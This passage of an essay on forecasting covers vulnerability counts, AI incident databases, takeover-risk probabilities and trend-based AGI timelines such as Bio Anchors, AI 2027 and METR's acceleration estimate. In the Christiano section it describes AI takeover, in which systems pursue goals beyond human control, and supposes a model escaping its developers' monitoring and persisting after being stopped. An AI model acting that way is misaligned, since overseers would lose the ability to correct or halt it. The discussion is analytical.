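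The upper end of FIRST's forecast range for 2025 was about 50,000, and FIRST counted 49,972 by the end of the year. Its median forecast of 45,505 was only about 9 percent too low, which seemed good at the time. Now that a second result has come in near the top of the range, it seems more likely that FIRST was underestimating how fast the count was growing.

#### Why the count rose

The number of catalogued flaws can rise without software getting worse. jgamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, traced most of the early excess to GitHub and VulnCheck, which had greatly expanded their work assigning CVE numbers. The two added more than 4,300 flaws beyond what the February model had forecast, about two thirds of the excess from January to April. This analysis starts from a February figure of 43,757, well below FIRST's published median, so its claim that the count was running 46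 percent above forecast overstates FIRST's error. jgamblin then raised the forecast for the year to 65,632, but even that was far too low by November.

By then AI had become the main explanation for the growth, and Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI-assisted searching was behind most of it. VulnCheck credits Anthropic's bug-finding programme, Glasswing, with only 442 of the year's flaws, about half a percent, so the rest came from many people using AI tools on many programs. FIRST's model drew on historical records from before this structural break.

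The higher rate may not last either. Researchers at Cisco Talos, a security group, expect the surge to level off once AI has finished searching old code, according to Martin Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. That is plausible, but companies are also writing new code faster, and better models may find flaws in programs that earlier ones had already searched.

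#### Flaws that attackers use

Most flaws never harm anyone because no attacker uses them. Microsoft published fixes for 1,415 flaws in October 2026, and attackers had exploited one of them. Forecasters interested in harm should therefore track the number of exploited flaws, which has grown more slowly. The US government keeps a list of flaws that it has confirmed were used in attacks, and KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted the additions to it. Google keeps its own count. The first two growth figures in the table assume that the 2026 rate continues through the end of the year, while the third compares the same part of each year.

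| Measure | 2025 | 2026 so far | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws recorded (CVE.ICU) | 48,150 | 97,664 by 14 November | 134 percent |
| Exploited flaws (Google) | 127 | 141 by the end of August | 67 percent |
| Exploited flaws (US government list) | 224 by 27 November | 324 by 27 November | 45 percent |

VulnCheck, by contrast, finds that attackers exploit a steady 1.4 percent or so of all recorded flaws, which would mean that the number of exploited flaws has also more than doubled. But 1.4 percent of 100,000 is 1,400, several times the number on either of the other lists, so VulnCheck must be counting much more broadly. All three sources show that exploitation has increased, but they differ on whether it has kept pace with discovery.

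Even the number of exploited flaws is only a rough guide to damage, because damage has a heavy tail. One flaw in a program that every hospital uses could do more damage than all the other flaws exploited that year combined.

### AI incident databases

Reporting effort affects counts of AI incidents even more. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, collects cases in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment. Its editors rely heavily on news stories, and they combine reports about the same case into one incident. A fatal car crash and a deepfake scam each count as one incident. Stanford University's AI Index reported 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56 percent more than for 2023.

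That increase could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more reporting. Suppose AI causes 1,000 incidents every year, and 100 reach the database. If journalists and editors find 150 the next year, the count rises by 50 percent even though AI caused no more harm. Reporting can also fall as a problem becomes familiar. In 2023 a New York lawyer made news around the world by filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Courts have since dealt with hundreds of similar filings, most of which got far less attention.

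The databases also count incidents without counting how often people use AI. Researchers can calculate Waymo's crash rate from its mileage, and American regulators require companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. But nobody knows how many times people used AI for medical advice or legal research last year, so incidents could rise even as the risk per use falls.

A method from ecology could help separate growth in incidents from growth in reporting. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking and releasing some, then checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one database lists 200 incidents, another lists 300, and 60 appear in both. The second database contains 30 percent of the incidents in the first. If it is equally likely to include any incident, its 300 entries are about 30 percent of all incidents, so the total is about 1,000. Two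 databases that draw on the same newspapers will overlap more than this method assumes, which makes the estimate too low. But repeating the calculation every year would still give some idea of which had grown.

### Catastrophes without a record

Forecasters have no past rate from which to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone or ends human control. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments shouldn't base decisions on anyone's probability for such an event. It compares this event with risks that people can estimate. A car insurer has data on past accidents, and its estimate might vary by 20 percent depending on which data it uses. No large asteroid has hit the Earth in recorded history, but astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they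 have observed, and physics gives a rough idea of how big an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. For AI, forecasters have neither a set of similar events nor a reliable theory.

That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Few participants changed their minds, despite months of discussion and prizes for persuading others.

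Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record on other questions can't show whose estimate to trust. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1 percent. They calculate that if the events' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with a logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

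Their example makes the task look harder than it is, because only one question in a hundred is about a rare event. A tester could ask only about rare events. If a forecaster gives 1 percent to each of 300 independent events, about three should happen, and the chance that none does is only 5 percent. A few hundred questions would therefore be enough to identify a forecaster who badly overestimates rare events in general. Their other objection still holds, however, because skill at forecasting volcanic eruptions and bank failures may not carry over to forecasting an AI takeover.

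#### The case for using a number anyway

Hickman (2024), in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, replies that people who reject these probabilities still rely on estimates of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, asks by how much. She adds that a crowd's forecast can be useful for events with few close precedents. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave Russia a 34 percent chance of invading Ukraine before 2023. They raised it to 45 percent by late January and 70 percent on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. This is a good example of how forecasters can update, but an AI takeover, unlike an invasion of a neighbouring country, has no precedent.

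Hickman argues that people can also use numerical forecasts to see what would change their minds. She imagines one person who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another who puts it at 10 percent. The first thinks there is a 1 percent chance that AI will help someone shut down the American power grid for a day, and the second thinks there is an 80 percent chance. Hickman supposes that if this happened, the first person might raise the catastrophe estimate to one in a thousand and the second might raise it to 10.2 percent.

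The first person's numbers can't all be right. A 1 percent chance of reaching a risk of one in 1,000 contributes one in 100,000 to today's risk, ten times the stated total of one in a million. If that total is right, the estimate has a 1 percent chance of rising to one in 10,000 at most. The error helps Hickman's case in a way, because nobody could have caught it if both people had only called the risk "small" or "serious".

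Many decisions don't need a precise probability. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a 1 percent chance of developing technology within a decade that humanity might not survive would justify precautions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a tenth of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur, each costing $10 trillion. It is worth buying if the probability of a catastrophe is above

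$1 billion / (0.1 × $10 trillion) = 0.1 percent

The median expert and the median superforecaster would both buy the precaution, although their probability estimates differ by a factor of eight. If it cost $10 billion, the break-even probability would be 1 percent, and they would disagree about whether to buy it. A pause in AI development would cost far more. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, so the dispute is about expensive measures. They worry that someone who counts extinction as an almost unlimited loss can use a tiny probability to justify any measure. That is a good reason to distrust the calculation when the probability is a guess, though refusing to calculate doesn't reduce the risk of paying for a measure that isn't worthwhile or rejecting one that is.

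#### Paul Christiano's warning

On 9 November 2026, Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and controlling what happens on Earth, with people unable to stop them. He said the chance was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, and hoped that governments would slow it down.

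A week later, Christiano told Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano* that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed. This is consistent with a 50 percent risk over three years. If that risk were constant, it would be about 21 percent a year, but Christiano expects much of it to come after the first year.

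His forecast will be hard to score. If there is a takeover, there may be nobody left to score it. If governments slow AI development and no takeover happens, he can say that the condition for his forecast was not met, and he would have a point, as Fauci did about COVID-19. Even three years of full-speed development without a takeover would be only modest evidence against him. He would have given that result a 50 percent chance, and a critic who thinks the risk is one in a thousand would have given it 99.9 percent, so it would only about double the odds favoring the critic's view over his.

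Some steps in his argument can be checked sooner. He told Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, within a year if development doesn't slow. If the risk of a takeover in that year is above 10 percent under the same condition, and a takeover requires superintelligence, he must think that superintelligence would have more than a 30 percent chance of leading to a takeover within the year. The 1/3 estimate draws on measured trends. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the hundreds of mathematical results AI produced in about a month helped change his mind. His argument would be weaker if AI research and METR's measures clearly slowed over the next year, and stronger if they sped up further.

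Christiano hasn't always expected AI to advance quickly. In 2021 he thought an AI was unlikely to win Olympiad gold by 2025. Hickman would treat a person's record of forecasting AI progress as evidence of how well they understand it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such a record helps in judging the person's forecasts of future milestones, but not their forecasts of extinction.

Christiano's conditional probability of more than 30 percent isn't based on a trend, since nobody has built a superintelligence. Experiments on weaker systems can still shift it somewhat. His estimate should fall if developers found a training method that kept working as models became more capable, and outside testers repeatedly failed to make those models deceive their users. It should rise if a model escaped its developers' monitoring during ordinary work and kept pursuing a goal after they had tried to stop it.

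## Dating AI milestones from trends

Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year draws on measured trends, but the arrival of superintelligence is an event. To predict an event from a trend, a forecaster has to choose a threshold, the level of the trend at which the event is assumed to occur. Many of the best-known AI forecasts are made this way. The threshold was easy to find in chess because programs and the human champion had ratings on the same scale. But nobody knows how much computing power AI would need to do a scientist's job, or what test score would show that it could.

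### From a doubtful threshold to a doubtful date

If a quantity grows exponentially, a mistake about the threshold moves the date by

Error in years = error in the logarithm of the level / yearly growth in the logarithm

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to replace programmers when its time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, reaches a certain length. If he is wrong about that length by a factor of ten, his date would be off by the time the horizon takes to double 3.32 times. That is 23 months if the horizon doubles every 7 months, or 13 months if it doubles every 4.

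The table shows the error in years for larger uncertainties and for other trends. Training compute has recently grown by roughly 4.5-fold a year, and computing power per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years.

| Threshold wrong by a factor of | Doubling every 4 months | Growing 4.5-fold a year | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 8 |
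| 1,000 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 25 |
| 10 billion | 11 | 15 | 19 | 83 |

The faster a trend grows, the less uncertainty about the threshold affects the predicted date. If the trend grows 4.5-fold a year, an uncertainty of ten orders of magnitude in the threshold, a factor of 10 billion, makes the date uncertain by only about 15 years.

A wrong growth rate causes a larger error in the forecast date when the threshold is farther away. Ten doublings take 5.8 years at 7 months each and 3.3 years at 4 months each, so using the wrong rate shifts the date by 2.5 years. For twenty doublings, the shift is five years. Even the 2.5-year error is larger than the error from misjudging the threshold tenfold, at either rate.

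### Computers and brains

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early forecast of this kind in *Mind Children* (1988). He extrapolated the growth of computing power to the threshold of the human brain, which he put at 10 trillion operations a second by scaling up an estimate for the retina. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and human-level AI to arrive at about the same time. The second date assumed that programmers would soon know how to use the hardware to produce such intelligence.

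The trend in computing power that Moravec extrapolated held up. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) gives 2008 as the year computers reached his figure, though Japan's Earth Simulator had already passed 30 trillion operations a second in 2002. But the figure was a poor predictor of human-level AI, which is 16 years overdue even though the fastest supercomputers now exceed the figure more than 100,000-fold. In an imaginary dialogue, Yudkowsky has Moravec say that two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift his date by only seven years or so. That arithmetic is correct if computing power doubles about every 13 months, but it covers only errors in estimating how much computing power is needed, and Moravec's larger mistake was to assume that enough computing power would produce human-level AI.

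Ray Kurzweil made the same comparison in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, but put the brain at 20 quadrillion operations a second, 2,000 times Moravec's figure. He predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach that speed in 2019. On price trends, the two men's disagreement about the brain's speed amounts to a 27-year difference in the date. Kurzweil allowed time for software and expected human-level AI in 2029. That date looks much more reasonable now than it did in 1999, but even if it proves correct, it would be poor evidence for his method, because he greatly overestimated how fast a $1,000 computer would be in 2019.

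### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, known as Biological Anchors, asked how much computation it would take to *train* a transformative AI, meaning one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her trend was effective compute:

Effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Cotra set the threshold by taking a weighted average of several guesses based on biology. The lowest was roughly the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up, and the highest was the computation performed by all animal brains in evolutionary history. These guesses differed by more than ten orders of magnitude. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she estimated a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

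Scott Alexander, who had co-written AI 2027 the year before, reviewed the forecast in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He relied on a report card by John Crox, who had compared the inputs to Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model with Epoch AI's data. Davidson's version used growth rates similar to the original's.

| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
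|---|---|---|
| Training compute | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computing, which is impressive because she made the forecast before the boom in data centres. Most of the error came from algorithms. Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to the threshold at about twelve orders of magnitude. Covering it takes 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. (Cotra's median was later than 2042 partly because she expected growth in spending to slow.)

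Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of six image-recognition models, in which the computing power needed to match an older model halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. She suspected that progress towards transformative AI would be slower than on a narrow task with a clear score, so she lowered the rate. The unadjusted trend would also have been too low, but her adjustment made the error larger. She had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

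The strange anchors that critics mocked mattered much less. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and Alexander reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result.

This doesn't show that the threshold was right. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, it gave 2030 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Alexander counts this in the method's favour because it matches what people now expect. But those expectations are untested, and nobody will know the true threshold until AI crosses it. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. Her original model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn had criticised it for treating important growth rates as fixed numbers, which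 left the uncertainty about those rates out of the final range.

### Aschenbrenner's straight lines

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. By his count, training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year and better algorithms added about as much, so effective compute was growing roughly tenfold a year. He expected further gains from removing limits on models, for instance by letting them reason at length and use tools.

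Aschenbrenner set his threshold by comparing AI models with people. He likened GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. He argued that another jump of that size by the end of 2027 could produce AI able to do the work of an AI researcher.

His trends have mostly held up. His figure of tenfold growth a year is close to the 10.7-fold in Epoch AI's data, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model three months after he published. The size of the largest training run may be an exception. In February 2026 the group behind AI 2027 estimated that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5 used a year earlier, but the group was very unsure because companies disclose so little.

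The comparison with schoolchildren is the weak part of the argument because it has no unit of measurement. GPT-4 beat most high-school students on many exams but could not hold down jobs that teenagers do well. Still, if matching an AI researcher requires 100 times more effective compute than Aschenbrenner thought, his predicted date would be only two years later, as long as effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year. He acknowledged that spending can't keep growing this fast for long. If effective compute then grew only threefold a year, each further tenfold increase would take about two years instead of one.

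### AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which AI takes over programming in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later. Kokotajlo's was 2028, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

Task time horizon was one of the main trends behind the AI 2027 scenario, and the threshold was the horizon at which AI could do the work of the best programmers. The scenario also relied on the assumptions that each doubling could come faster than the last and that automated programmers would speed up the research leading to every later milestone. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* concedes that there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate to those later milestones and that intuition was needed instead.

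A revision in April 2026 shows how much the threshold and the slope each affect a forecast date. It concerned the "Automated Coder", the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo lowered the required horizon, at 80 percent success, from three years of work to one, and shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. The record horizon was then about 1.5 hours, so with 2,000 hours in a working year, the change in threshold reduced the number of doublings needed from 12 to 10.4. The lower threshold brings the date forward by about 9 months, and the faster doubling by another 16.

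His median moved somewhat less, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Constant doubling every 4 months would not reach even the lower threshold until autumn 2029. The earlier date depends on doublings getting faster.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were unsure whether any finite time horizon would be a sufficient threshold (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They put more weight on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the excess grows from 1 to 19 in 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

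In this version, the starting level affects the date much more than the threshold does. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the figure in their full model, adds less than four months. Starting from an uplift of about 4, which Anthropic's employees had reported, would give September 2027. Starting from 1.04, the low end of a METR study, gives the spring of 2030, although METR thought its results were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

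The authors' overall forecasts for the Automated Coder in August 2026 were:

| | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 90 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The authors work together and share a model, yet their 90 percent dates are up to 40 years apart. They were somewhat reassured that three methods, based on time horizon, uplift and revenue, gave Kokotajlo similar dates. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the authors admit they could have been biased towards confirming their existing views.

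#### How the authors graded themselves

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the pace of events with the pace in the group's own scenario. It concludes that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, but that most of the scenario's descriptions of the year were about right.

| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
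| Score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85 percent | 74.5 percent |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The figure of 65 percent comes from averaging categories of predictions. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75 percent, because seven of them were about computing power, which grew roughly on schedule. Time horizons, the trend that mattered most to the date, grew at 66 percent of the pace on the published graph, but that graph contained an error. They grew at 104 percent of the pace in a typical fast run of the actual model.

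By August the authors had raised their overall estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. These are good results for a detailed story, but they are evidence only about the trends. AI 2027's most famous prediction, that AI would go from writing code to superintelligence within a few months, was not yet due.

### Whether trends can give a date at all

Yudkowsky thinks that forecasts like Moravec's and Cotra's are wrong in principle. He expects AGI to arrive eventually, because people keep working on it and brains prove that it is possible. But he argues that its date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. They have a poor measure of the second and know almost nothing about the third, and ignorance of any one of them is enough to make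 the predicted date unreliable.

He illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to date the end of the world without knowing the current minimum. He doesn't think biology supplies the missing number either. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers use 20 watts.

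Cotra had tried to account for growing knowledge by letting algorithmic progress lower the computing requirement each year. Holden Karnofsky, then her colleague, defended the anchors as a way to bound the date, not pinpoint it. If training with a certain amount of computation would very probably work, AI should arrive by the time companies can afford that amount, and a better idea would only bring the date forward. Christiano also expects large changes to show up in trends beforehand. People on this side argue that a forecaster who refuses to extrapolate still has to plan for some date, and will probably choose it with less evidence.

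Cotra's forecast failed in a way that supports both sides. Yudkowsky had said that progress in knowledge was much harder to quantify than computing power, and most of her error was in her estimate of that progress. He also expected AI earlier than she did, though he gave few dates, and his even-odds bet on 2030 wasn't entirely serious. But he expected a change of paradigm that no measure of algorithmic progress would capture. Alexander argues that no such change has come so far, and that scaling has mostly continued as the extrapolators predicted. Crox could also find the wrong input in Cotra's model and replace it, which a critic can't do when a forecast has no stated inputs.

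The stability of the anchors' forecast over time shows that the trend was regular, but it doesn't show that the threshold was right, because a forecaster with the wrong threshold would get a stable answer too. In a passage of Yudkowsky's dialogue that *Bio Anchors* reproduces, a speaker for Open Philanthropy defends the method by saying that it would have pointed to around 2050 in earlier years too. Yudkowsky replies that it will still show AGI 30 years away two years before the end of the world. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that the field has no resolved forecasts of AGI to calibrate against.

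### When the trend feeds on itself

All these calculations become less reliable if AI speeds up AI research. The rate of progress then depends on how capable AI has already become, so the past rate, which people achieved without much help from AI, is a poor guide to the future rate.

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best public evidence that this has started. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR also warned that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

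Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling of progress would imply about researchers:

- Growth in training compute hasn't sped up, so better algorithms have to supply the whole gain. If the two used to contribute equally, algorithmic progress must triple for the total to double. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3.
- Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must be 4 to 9 times as productive.
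- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report working about 12 times faster with AI, which is consistent with Cotra's figure. But people judge their own speed badly. In METR's trial of early 2025 tools, programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them faster. If Cotra's figure is right and the gains compound, the simplest extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

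The AI 2027 team changed its dates within days. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translates METR's findings into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, five months ahead of the team's scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 percent. All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Such a system would let a company replace its whole research staff. In August, Kokotajlo had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The team puts the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

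Their methods give medians from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, so the agreement is less reassuring than it seems. If AI accounts for 80 percent of METR's lower, all-developer estimate of 1.4, the speed-up from AI is only about 1.3, and their August model would have much less to explain.

Even a written threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as a doubling, plausibly due to AI, of the fastest earlier sustained rate. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra reads METR's results as showing that it already has. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values below and above a doubling, so it can't show which is right. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July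 models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

To illustrate how feedback changes a forecast date, suppose a milestone is four years away at the old rate of progress, and progress is now twice as fast. The table gives the time to reach that milestone, and one twice as far away, under different assumptions.

| What happens to the speed | Four years away at the old rate | Eight years away at the old rate |
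|---|---|---|
| Falls back to the old rate | 4 years | 8 years |
| Stays at twice the old rate | 2 years | 4 years |
| Doubles after every two years' worth of progress | 18 months | 22.5 months |
| Doubles after every year's worth of progress | 11 months | 12 months |

With the strongest feedback, a mistake about the threshold that would have shifted the predicted date by four years at the old rate shifts it by about three weeks. Yudkowsky's objection about the unknown threshold is then much weaker, but a forecaster needs to know how strong the feedback is and whether an obstacle, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, will stop it. The available measurements cover about a year.

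In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that progress is speeding up but thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.
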